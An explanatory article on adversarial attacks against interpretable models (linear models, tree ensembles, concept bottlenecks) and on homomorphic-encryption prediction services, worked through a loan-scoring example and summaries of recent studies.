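# Adversarial robustness of explainable models and encrypted prediction

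## How explained and encrypted prediction services work

A prediction service is a machine-learning model that a company runs on its own computers and lets customers use over a network. The customer sends in data, such as a medical image or a credit history, and gets back a class or a score. Some services return an explanation with each answer. Others accept encrypted data and compute on it without decrypting it. Both features are meant to make a service easier to trust, and they also change what an attacker can see and do.

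Take one loan application. An applicant enters three figures on her phone: a yearly income of 40 thousand, debts of 15 thousand and 2 years in her present job. Her phone is the client, the party that supplies the input and reads the result. The lender's computer is the server, the party that holds and runs the model. Suppose that the model is a weighted sum,

score = 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in job − 10,

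and that the lender grants the loan when the score is zero or more. Hers comes to 20 − 15 + 4 − 10 = −1, and the lender turns her down.

### Explanations, and inputs made to mislead

The loan formula is an interpretable model, which means its own structure shows the reason for its output. Anyone with access to the weights can see why the applicant failed. A small decision tree is also interpretable. For example, it might check whether the debt is above 14 and, if so, refuse the loan when the income is below 60. A neural network with millions of weights is not interpretable, so a service that uses one has to compute its explanations separately.

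Most of these are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. The loan formula's gradient is the same for every applicant: 0.5 for income, −1 for debt and 2 for years in the job. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one applicant to the next.

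LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without access to the model's internals. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, has the model score each one, and fits a small linear model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation. Here they would reproduce the lender's weights, because the lender's model is already linear.

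SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the applicant with a reference, such as an average applicant who earns 50, owes 10, has 5 years in the job and scores 15. The software replaces the reference figures with hers one at a time, records how much each replacement changes the score, and averages those changes over all possible orders. She scores 16 points below the average applicant, and SHAP attributes −5 to income, −5 to debt and −6 to years in the job. The order makes no difference in a linear model, but it does in other models, and twenty features allow more than 10¹⁸ orders, so practical tools take samples or use shortcuts. Income has a positive gradient because more income would raise her score, and a negative SHAP value because her below-average income lowered it.

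A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. The software searches for the smallest change that gets the loan approved. The applicant would qualify with a debt of 14, an income of 42, or two and a half years in the job. Which change is smallest depends on how the service chooses to weigh a thousand in debt against half a year of employment, since no formula determines the right weighting.

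Now suppose that she earns 40 but types 42. Her entry is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose to make a model give a wrong or chosen output. The model does the same arithmetic as for the counterfactual, and the two cases differ only in whether her income really rose.

### Computing on numbers the server cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects the application only on its way to the lender. Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Faster CryptoNets* that the server needs the key to compute a prediction and then holds the plain data, which the server's owner could sell or thieves could steal. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by letting the server compute on encrypted data without being able to read it.

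A toy cipher shows how this is possible. It is far too small to be safe, but the real ones follow the same plan. All arithmetic is modulo 997, so only the remainder after division by 997 counts. The phone keeps a secret number, s = 7. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random a and a small random error e, computes

b = a·s + 10m + e,

and sends the pair (a, b). Whoever knows s can subtract a·s from b, which leaves 10m + e, then divide by ten and round to get m.

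Suppose the form also asks how long she has lived at her present address and how long she lived at the one before. Her answers are 3 and 4 years, and the lender wants the total. For m = 3 the phone picks a = 100 and e = 1, so b = 700 + 30 + 1 = 731. For m = 4 it picks a = 50 and e = −2, so b = 350 + 40 − 2 = 388. The server receives (100, 731) and (50, 388) and adds them part by part, without learning either number of years or their sum. The result is (150, 1119), or (150, 122) modulo 997. The phone computes 122 − 150·7 = −928, which is 69 modulo 997. Dividing by ten and rounding gives 7, the right total. The secret is also 7, but only by coincidence.

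The small noise e protects the secret s. Without it, anyone who knew or guessed a single answer on the form could work out the key. For example, (100, 730) and m = 3 give 100·s = 700, so s = 7. Even with noise, an attacker could quickly try all 997 possible secrets, so real schemes replace a and s with long vectors. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula as b = s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ + μ + e, where μ is the scaled message. Without e, a few hundred such equations could be solved by the elimination method taught at school. With e, each elimination step also combines the errors, which soon become large enough to hide the answer. Cryptographers call this the learning-with-errors problem and believe it is hard even for quantum computers.

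However, the noise grows as the server computes. Multiplying the first ciphertext by 6 gives (600, 398), which decrypts to 186 and rounds to 19, although 6 × 3 is 18. The error has grown from 1 to 6, and the toy cipher tolerates only errors below 5, half the distance between neighbouring messages. Real schemes leave more room for noise, but a deep computation still uses it up. The server then has to run bootstrapping, which reduces the noise in a ciphertext without revealing the message to the server. Bootstrapping is slow, and it took between 63% and 82% of the running time when Biswas and colleagues timed Orion, a framework for encrypted neural networks.

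Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder than adding them. Decryption computes b − a·s, so the product of two ciphertexts involves s², and the new ciphertext has three parts instead of two. The server reduces it to two parts using auxiliary keys that the client prepares in advance. These keys let the server compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them, and they can be very large. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined one configuration in which a single group of these keys came to 21 GiB, on a chip with 32 GiB of memory.

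### Why encrypted networks use polynomials

The loan formula needs only additions and multiplications by known weights, so the server could evaluate it under encryption unchanged. A neural network alternates these weighted sums with a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The server cannot compute ReLU exactly using additions and multiplications, because these produce only polynomials and ReLU is not one. It also cannot check whether a number is positive or negative, because it has only ciphertexts.

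The idea of running a whole neural network on encrypted inputs goes back to *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), which also introduced the simplest way round this obstacle. It replaced ReLU and similar functions with the square, x², the non-linear polynomial of lowest degree. Polynomials of higher degree can follow ReLU more closely but need more multiplications in a row. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number as log₂ d, rounded up, for a polynomial of degree d. In its method, the network learns the polynomial's coefficients during training. An 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, learned 0.2339x² + 1.1185x − 0.0533.

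The polynomial approximates ReLU well only over a limited range. At x = 100, ReLU returns 100, but the polynomial returns about 2,450. Elkhatib and colleagues therefore clip the values that enter the polynomial, but clipping also requires a comparison, which additions and multiplications cannot reproduce exactly. Encrypted networks can still be nearly as accurate as unencrypted ones on ordinary inputs. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 92.2% accuracy with encryption and 92.8% without it for ResNet-20, a common 20-layer image classifier, and 74.4% and 76.5% for the larger ResNet-34.

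How much a service needs polynomials depends on the encryption scheme. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, Narasimhan (2026) sorts the main schemes by the arithmetic they offer. BFV computes exactly on whole numbers. CKKS works on real numbers with a small approximation error, which suits neural networks, and one CKKS ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers that the server processes together. TFHE works on single bits or small numbers. Its bootstrapping removes the noise and, in the same step, looks up the encrypted value in a table chosen by the server. A table can hold ReLU exactly, so TFHE needs no polynomial substitute, but the server must run at least one bootstrapping step per activation.

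### Serving trees and networks, and what it costs

Credit scoring often uses tables of figures like the loan form, and decision trees remain hard to beat on such data. The server can compare the encrypted debt with 14, but the result is also encrypted, so the server cannot use it to choose a branch. In many designs, it therefore follows every branch. In SumPath, the server puts an encrypted 0 on the branch that the application takes at each node and an encrypted 1 on the other, then adds up the values from the root to each leaf. Only the leaf that the application reaches has a total of 0. A table lookup at each leaf turns a total of 0 into that leaf's answer and any other total into 0, and the sum over all the leaves is the encrypted prediction.

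In *Signed Dyadic Path Encoding for Efficient Non-Interactive Private Decision Tree Evaluation*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nearly halved the computation this method needs. They chose the marks so that every path has a different total, which lets one lookup decide between two neighbouring leaves. Under TFHE, a tree of depth 3 takes about 0.09 seconds on one thread of a desktop processor. A query works out at 16 KB per feature, so the loan form, with its three figures, would need 48 KB. The encrypted reply is 3 KB. A practical scoring model would add up many trees. For a task with seven classes and 80 trees per class, they measured 13.5 seconds on 16 threads.

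Faster ways to serve such an ensemble sacrifice some privacy. Meng and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving XGBoost Inference*, ran boosted trees in 0.32 to 0.49 seconds, compared with about a millisecond without encryption. They encrypted the features with an order-preserving cipher, under which the larger of two numbers always has the larger ciphertext, and used homomorphic encryption only to add up the leaf scores. The server can then compare encrypted values directly and follow a single path through each tree. However, it also learns those paths, and if the applicant applies twice, it can tell in which application she reported the higher income.

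Encrypted prediction takes longer with neural networks. An unencrypted network takes milliseconds per prediction, but according to *PRICE* (2026), a paper on encrypted image classification for mobile devices, the shallow network in *CryptoNets* took around 250 seconds per image. Ke and colleagues now classify one CIFAR-10 image in 9.87 seconds with ResNet-20, a much deeper network, on one Ascend accelerator chip. The time depends heavily on hardware. Biswas and colleagues measured 866.5 seconds for Orion with the same architecture on a single processor thread, and about three hours for ResNet-34 on full-sized photographs.

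Published timings are easy to misread. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* gives an average of 10.8 seconds per image for ResNet-20, but the images were processed in a batch of 64 that took 691 seconds. A single applicant would wait the full 691 seconds. Elkhatib and colleagues report about 0.01 seconds for some transformer-type networks, but these first process the image unencrypted, and only the final classification step runs under encryption.

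None of these times includes an explanation. The applicant could compute one herself with LIME, which needs only answers to altered copies of her form. But at 13.5 seconds per answer, a thousand copies sent one after another would take nearly four hours.

### Who sees what

In encrypted prediction, the client encrypts the input, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the result. In the loan example, the applicant's phone encrypts the three figures and uploads them, the server computes an encrypted score and sends it back, and the phone decrypts it. The lender sees how much data arrived and when, but learns nothing about the applicant's income or debts. If the protocol ends there, the lender doesn't learn the score either. The applicant sees the decrypted score, since the service would be no use to her otherwise.

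Some designs also show the client the inner values of the lender's network. Because non-linear functions take the most computation, the server computes only the weighted sums and returns them after every layer. The client decrypts them, applies ReLU, encrypts the results and sends them back, which avoids bootstrapping. SAFHIRE, built by Biswas and colleagues, works this way, but the server shuffles the values of each inner layer into a secret random order before sending them. It ran up to 7.6 times faster than Orion.

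| Design | What the server sees | What the client sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network under encryption | sizes and timing of messages | final output |
| Client computes the activations | sizes and timing of messages | all intermediate values and the final output |
| SAFHIRE (Biswas and colleagues) | sizes and timing of messages | intermediate values in shuffled order and the final output |
| Order-preserving trees (Meng and Feigenbaum) | the order of the feature values and the path through each tree | the summed score |

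### Breaking the protocol and choosing the input

An attacker can depart from the protocol, or follow it to the letter with a harmful input. Cryptography treats these two cases very differently.

Most encrypted prediction systems assume parties who are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Narasimhan acknowledges the limits of this assumption. In his software, which combines encrypted statistics from several institutions, a participant can send a well-formed ciphertext that does not hold its honest contribution, and the software raises no error. Such cheating takes little effort in the toy cipher, where the pair (0, 10) decrypts to 1 under every secret key. If 1 stands for "refused", a lender can send (0, 10) to every applicant without ever running the model.

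Stronger protocols guard against malicious parties, who may send anything. Cryptographers define this security by comparison with an imaginary arrangement called the ideal model, in which the applicant gives her figures to an honest third party and the lender gives it the formula. The third party computes the score and tells only the applicant. A protocol is secure if an attacker, whatever she does in the real exchange, gains nothing she could not also have gained in the ideal model.

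However, the honest third party accepts any figures. If an applicant who earns 40 reports an income of 42, the third party correctly computes the score for 42, and she gets the loan. Her ciphertexts are well formed and she has followed the protocol. Security against malicious parties therefore prevents deviations from the protocol but does not prevent adversarial examples. Encryption may even make things slightly worse for the lender, who can no longer look at the form and notice something odd.

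The ideal model also permits an applicant to copy the lender's model with four valid queries. If she enters zeros in all three fields, she receives the score −10. If she enters 1 for income and zeros elsewhere, she receives −9.5, so the weight of income is 0.5. Two more queries give her the rest of the formula. Biswas and colleagues note that extraction from final outputs is possible in all the designs they compare and is out of scope for all of them.

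When a protocol has several rounds, a client can more easily go beyond choosing its input and deviate from the protocol. SAFHIRE's client may start with any image, but in the next round it must apply ReLU to the values it has just decrypted and return the result. A client that instead returns a 1 followed by zeros is deviating, and each such message would reveal one column of the layer's weights if the server did not shuffle its answers. Biswas and colleagues therefore include arbitrary client messages in every round in their threat model.

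### What a service might promise

"Secure" and "private" can mean at least six different things here, and a service can keep one promise while it breaks another.

Input confidentiality means that the lender cannot learn what the applicant wrote. Homomorphic encryption provides it, as long as the key stays on her phone. Model confidentiality means that the applicant should learn nothing about the lender's model beyond what the answers reveal. As the four queries show, the answers can reveal the whole model, and an explanation reveals more than an answer alone. Song and colleagues protect the query but do not treat their tree as confidential.

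Correct computation means that the lender ran the promised model on the submitted form. Encryption alone does not ensure this, as the pair (0, 10) shows. The lender could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about it. A computation proved correct in this way can still be fragile.

A prediction is stable if small changes to the input do not alter it. The strongest guarantee of stability is a certified radius, a proven distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. A model that refuses every loan applicant is perfectly stable, so stability does not imply accuracy. Stable predictions also do not guarantee stable explanations. A network may refuse two almost identical applications, but its attributions may put most of the weight on debt for one and on years in the job for the other. Stable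 explanations therefore need a separate guarantee, and they may matter more than the score to an applicant who is deciding whether to pay off a debt or stay in her job.

The sixth promise, training-data privacy, covers the past borrowers whose records the lender used to train its model. Neither scores nor explanations should reveal who they were or what they owed. The usual formal version is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the distribution of what is released. Encrypting a new application does not protect the past borrowers, because the applicant still decrypts the same score that an unencrypted service running the same model would have sent her, apart from rounding and approximation, and so receives anything it reveals about them.

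## Attacks on linear models and decision trees

The loan applicant who entered an income of 42 instead of 40 could work out from the model's formula how much she needed to lie. Yet Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that people in regulated fields often believe interpretability promotes robustness. For a linear model, simple algebra is enough to test this belief.

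### The smallest change that flips a linear model

Like the loan formula, a linear model is a weighted sum plus a constant b, and the sign of the score decides the class. Suppose that an attacker may change every feature by up to ε. A change of ε in feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|·ε, and the attacker can make all these movements point the same way by choosing to raise or lower each feature according to the sign of its weight. Together they move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians write ‖w‖₁. The score therefore reaches zero at

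ε = |score| / ‖w‖₁.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1 gives the input x = (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε needs ε = 1/3.5 ≈ 0.286 to bring the score to zero. Lowering the first and third features by that amount and raising the second gives (0.714, 0.786, 0.714), which has a score of zero. Any larger step in the same direction flips the class.

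No smaller change per feature, in any direction, can flip the prediction, because changes of up to 0.286 can move the score by at most 0.286 × 3.5. So 0.286 is also a certified radius, and one division gives both the size of the best attack and an exact guarantee. For most other models, an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip, and a proof gives only a smaller lower bound.

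The smallest change that flips the prediction depends on how we measure it. In Euclidean distance, the attacker does best by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, and the smallest change has length |score| / ‖w‖₂ = 1/√5.25 ≈ 0.436. If we instead add up the absolute changes to the features, the attacker does best by changing only the first feature, which has the largest weight, from 1 to 0.5.

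This last case matters for readability because linear models are often made readable by training them to rely on few features. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained two linear models to tell handwritten twos from sixes. Both misclassified 1.5% of the test images, but the sparse model, which relied on few pixels, was markedly easier to fool. They attributed this to its large weights on those pixels. A model with many small weights can also be fooled if the attacker may change every pixel slightly. For example, if each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every pixel by 0.013 in the direction that lowers the score is enough to bring a score of 1 down to zero.

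The distance also depends on the units. The loan formula has weights of the same three sizes as the example, and the applicant misses approval by one point, so her distance is also 0.286. That means 286 more in income, 286 less in debt and about three and a half months longer in the job. These count as equal steps only because the form measures money in thousands and time in years. Researchers usually rescale each feature by its standard deviation before they set a budget.

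The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on neural networks, applies the same rule with the gradient of the model's error in place of the weights. The result is exact for a linear model, but for a network it is an approximation that gets worse farther from the original input.

### Small steps across a split

A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to decide how to change an input. But the output jumps at each split. The tree described earlier refuses a loan when the debt is above 14 and the income is below 60. A low earner who owes 14.01 needs to reduce her debt by only 0.01 to avoid refusal, but the tree gives her the same output as a low earner who owes 30. With a linear model, the lender can recognize a close decision from a score near zero.

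For a single tree, the nearest input that changes the answer is easy to find. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "debt above 14 and income below 60", and software can measure the distance to every box with a different answer. Services more often use ensembles. A random forest averages many trees, each grown independently on a random sample of the data. Boosting, as in the popular XGBoost software, adds up smaller trees, each of which corrects the sum so far. A person can read any one of these trees but hardly the sum of two hundred. The ensemble still divides the inputs into a finite number of boxes, as *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out, so exact analysis is possible in principle, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

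Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They started from a classic logic puzzle in which the goal is to make every clause in a list true at once. A typical clause is "A or not B or C". They turned each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 when the clause is true and −n when it is false, where n is the number of clauses. With 13 clauses, one false clause makes the sum of the outputs 12 − 13 = −1. Only a solution to the puzzle gives a positive score, so a fast method for finding positive inputs would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

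Finding the nearest flip may be easier for trees trained on real data than in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each question in the trees, such as "is the debt below 14?", becomes one of these variables, and each leaf gets a variable as well. The constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a debt below 14 is also below 18, and activate exactly one leaf in each tree, the one the answers lead to. A further constraint requires the values of the active leaves to add up to the opposite class. The solver then minimises the distance from the original input. If it runs to the end, the flip it returns is guaranteed to be the nearest.

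Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool, by every measure of distance, on 100 images of twos and sixes that all the models classified correctly. Yet they misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images, respectively. The two linear models were less accurate but harder to fool. The comparison with the neural network is less exact because the only attack on it was a gradient search, which can miss a closer image that changes the prediction.

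For a service concerned only with a fixed perturbation budget, an easier question is whether any perturbation within that budget flips the prediction. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that both questions can generally be answered exactly for decision trees, though this takes a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

### Training trees to resist

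Ordinary decision tree training chooses the split that best separates the classes. Suppose many good borrowers owe 13.9 and many bad ones owe 14.1. A split at 14 separates them perfectly, but any of them can cross it by changing their debt by 0.2. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead scores each split by its worst case when every training point may move by up to ε, which favours splits with few points nearby. *Treant* (2019) sorts the points at each split into those that stay left, those that stay right and those an attacker could push either way, and assigns each movable point the larger of its two possible losses.

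Robustness of this kind somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore adds a setting for the share of points that an attacker moves, since only some malware authors will rewrite their code to evade a detector. All these methods choose one split at a time, which could lead to a poor tree overall. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) used exact solvers to compute the best possible robust trees and found that the trees built one split at a time were close to optimal. According to *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), Andriushchenko and Hein developed a way to train boosted trees with provable guarantees in 2019.

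Training against one kind of change can weaken a model against another. Kantchelian and colleagues added misleading images with up to 28 altered pixels to every round of boosting. The resulting model was the hardest to fool in their comparison when they counted changed pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees when they measured the size of the changes.

### Phishing and intrusion classifiers under five attacks

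Security companies use tree ensembles to flag phishing pages and hostile network traffic, and their analysts use SHAP attributions to decide how to respond to alerts. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how well the models and the attributions hold up under attack. They used a phishing data set with 10,000 web addresses and 48 features, and three sets of network records: UNSW-NB15 with 43 features, NF-ToN-IoT with 10, and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted traffic, with 83. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each data set, and a small neural network on the first two data sets. They limited each attack to moving a feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations.

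The network faced two attacks that use its gradient, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. The trees faced three that only send queries:

- ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging one feature at a time and watching the score.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that make the model's error worse. It had 150 queries per input.
- HopSkipJump sees only the predicted class and searches along the boundary between classes.

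The Robustness Index (RI) is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over all budgets from zero to the maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) tracks the attributions. Let D(ε) be the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at budget ε. Then

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε.

Rajhans and Khawarey computed the ESI values below from inputs that ZOO had altered.

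| Data set | Model | Accuracy, no attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
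| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO, with an index of 0.98, but its index falls to 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO does poorly because the output of trees is flat between splits. A small change that crosses no split leaves the score unchanged, so ZOO estimates a gradient of zero and moves in an effectively random direction. When Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, the index on the phishing data stayed the same. They also repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the average gap between the two attacks was 0.53 to 0.58 for each data set. The output of forests is also flat between splits, but the forests they tested had deeper trees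 with more splits, which probably explains why ZOO was more effective against them.

The index can only be interpreted relative to the attack used to compute it. A high value may only reflect a weak attack, and even a low value does not rule out a stronger one. The index also averages accuracy, so on the balanced phishing data a model that labels every page as phishing would score 0.5, higher than XGBoost's score under Square Attack.

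The gradient attacks on the neural network show how easily a weak attack can go unnoticed. In an earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey found that PGD did less damage than the single step of FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. They now attribute this to the step size, which they say caused steps to be clipped at small budgets. Another possible reason is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Their measurements fit this explanation, because PGD overtook FGSM on UNSW-NB15 once ten steps could cover the full 0.3.

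The attacks also weren't limited to feature values that real pages and traffic can have. A feature that records whether a page has an insecure form is 0 or 1, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations gives it a value that no page produces. Byte and packet counts depend on each other, but the attacks changed them separately. Real attackers may therefore have less success against these models than the attacks in the table.

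The explanations changed even when the predictions did not. On the phishing data, XGBoost's ESI was 0.111 under ZOO and 0.117 under Square Attack, so the attributions drifted early whether or not the attack succeeded. An analyst could see the correct alert and still look at the wrong part of the page. The drift was a side effect of these attacks, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately, as Mia and Pritom (2025) did with six attacks on explanation methods in *Explainable but Vulnerable*.

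ESI divides the drift by its final value, so it measures how early the drift happens but not how large it is. This makes it a less informative measure of stability than its name suggests. In a linear model, the SHAP value of each feature changes by its weight times the change in the feature. If every feature moves by the full budget, the drift grows linearly and ESI is exactly 0.5, regardless of the size of the weights. If the drift instead reaches its maximum at the first budget above zero, the usual trapezoidal approximation on a grid of ten budgets gives 1/18, or 0.056, which is XGBoost's value on HIKARI-2021.

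This makes the comparison between the two kinds of ensemble shaky. Under ZOO, the forest had the higher ESI on all four data sets. Under Square Attack, XGBoost had the higher ESI on HIKARI-2021, and the difference on NF-ToN-IoT was within the noise. Rajhans and Khawarey explain the reversal by noting that XGBoost's attributions in that case drifted about ten times as far as the forest's, but more gradually. However, they computed XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities, so the factor of ten is not a like-for-like comparison either.

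### Models that predict through named concepts

Images have no readable features like income or debt, so a concept-bottleneck model creates some. One part of the model, usually a neural network, estimates named concepts from the image, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". A second part, often linear, predicts the class from those concepts alone, so the concepts serve as the explanation.

An attacker can corrupt the concepts a model reports without changing its predicted class. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that searches for a barely visible change to the image that alters the concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. The attack can erase existing concepts, introduce absent ones, or do both. In the paper's example, a knee X-ray keeps its correct arthritis grade, but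 the model reports severe bone spurs that do not exist, and a doctor might prescribe drugs or surgery for them.

An attacker has many ways to change the concepts without changing the class, because the part of the model that maps concepts to classes is linear. Suppose the three features in the example with w = (2, −1, 0.5) were concepts. Raising the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.2 changes the score by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A model with 312 concepts and 15 classes has only 14 independent differences between class scores, so the concepts can change in at least 298 independent directions without affecting the class. The attacker still has to find an image that produces such a change. Sinha and colleagues found this easier when the two parts of the model were trained together than when the concept part was trained first, probably because joint training ties the concepts to accidental features of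 the classes.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, which changes the predicted class but not the predicted concepts, so that a correct-looking explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, asks how far the concept values must move to change the predicted class. For a linear second part, the answer is the Euclidean formula from above, with the difference between the two classes' weights in place of w. On a bird data set with 312 concepts and 15 species, the average distance was 0.46. Sridhar claims that a new training method raises it to more than 4,200 while lowering accuracy by 2.2%. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, and 4,200 cannot be a real distance between them. If even one image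 were that far from the nearest other class, the model would have to give every bird the same label.

Earlier studies disagreed on whether a concept bottleneck makes a model more robust, and Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why. They used image generators that produce a picture from a list of random numbers and a set of concepts that can be switched on or off. They changed either the random numbers or the concepts, then gave the resulting picture to an ordinary classifier and to a concept-bottleneck model built on the same network. On pictures of birds, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the random numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts. Whether a study finds that a bottleneck helps or hurts can therefore depend on which changes it tests.

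Neither design did consistently better on their other measurements. When they flipped concepts at random, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often on birds, but the difference was statistically significant only when they flipped five. On a simpler data set of ten everyday classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Increasing the number of concepts from 18 to 36 brought no clear benefit. All the pictures came from image generators, so the results may not apply to photographs or to attacks on individual pixels.

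### What readability gives each side

A readable model is no harder to fool than an opaque one, but its owner can measure how hard it is to fool. A lender can compute the certified radius of every application and ask for a payslip whenever a small misstatement would change the decision. A security company can run an exact search for adversarial examples on a modest tree ensemble before deploying it. When a model explains its predictions with named concepts, a reviewer can compare a concept such as "curved beak" with the picture. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that this could make hidden manipulations easier to discover than in models whose explanations are only heatmaps.

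Attackers can use the same information that makes a model explainable. An attacker who knows a linear model's weights can compute an adversarial input without searching for one, and explanations can help when the model is hidden. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025) reports that attacks guided by explanation methods evaded several detectors at high rates while the malicious traffic still functioned as intended.

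Keeping the model secret would remove the defender's advantage if it also kept out independent reviewers, and it would delay an attacker only a little. Four queries were enough to copy the loan formula, and an attacker can use counterfactual explanations to reconstruct a decision tree exactly. Square Attack worked against XGBoost with 150 scores per input, without knowing any of the model's splits.

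## Inputs that change the explanation but not the prediction

A function of two inputs is enough to show how an attacker can change an explanation while the prediction stays the same:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(4x₁, 4x₂).

Changing the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) leaves the output at 4 but changes the gradient from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Each feature changes by only 0.01, yet all the weight in the explanation moves from the first feature to the second.

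A ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂), because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and here the only crease runs along x₁ = x₂. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the crease. A linear model has a single piece, so changing the input doesn't change its gradient.

Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input and multiplies each entry by the change in that feature from the reference. If the reference is (0, 0), the line to each input stays on one side of the crease, so the attribution also flips from (4, 0) to (0, 4). SHAP with the same reference moves only from (2.02, 1.98) to (1.98, 2.02). Because SHAP averages differences between outputs, its values can jump only where the output does, as at a tree's splits.

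### Steering the explanation of an image

To impose an explanation of their choice, attackers pick a target hᵗ and look for an altered input x′ that makes

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

as small as possible. Here h is the explanation, g is the list of class outputs, and γ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. Attackers who know the network's weights can follow the gradient of this expression downhill. In a ReLU network, however, the gradient of a gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the search gets no direction. They therefore run it on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces ReLU:

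softplus_β(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)).

A large β keeps the copy close to the original, and the altered image usually works on the original too.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, demonstrated the problem on 512 ImageNet photographs that the small network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and required the predicted class to stay the same. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the importance heatmap as far as possible from its original position. A third moved the heatmap to a chosen region. In one picture, it moved the heatmap to a cloud above a truck, and the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck.

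Damage to the explanations was measured by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The second measure is strict, since random noise of the same size as the attacks left an overlap of less than 30% even though the overall shape of the heatmaps hardly changed. The deliberate attacks did far more damage than noise on both measures, and integrated gradients resisted them best. Explanations based on influential training images instead of pixels were also fragile. On average, only two of the top five images remained in the top five after an attack.

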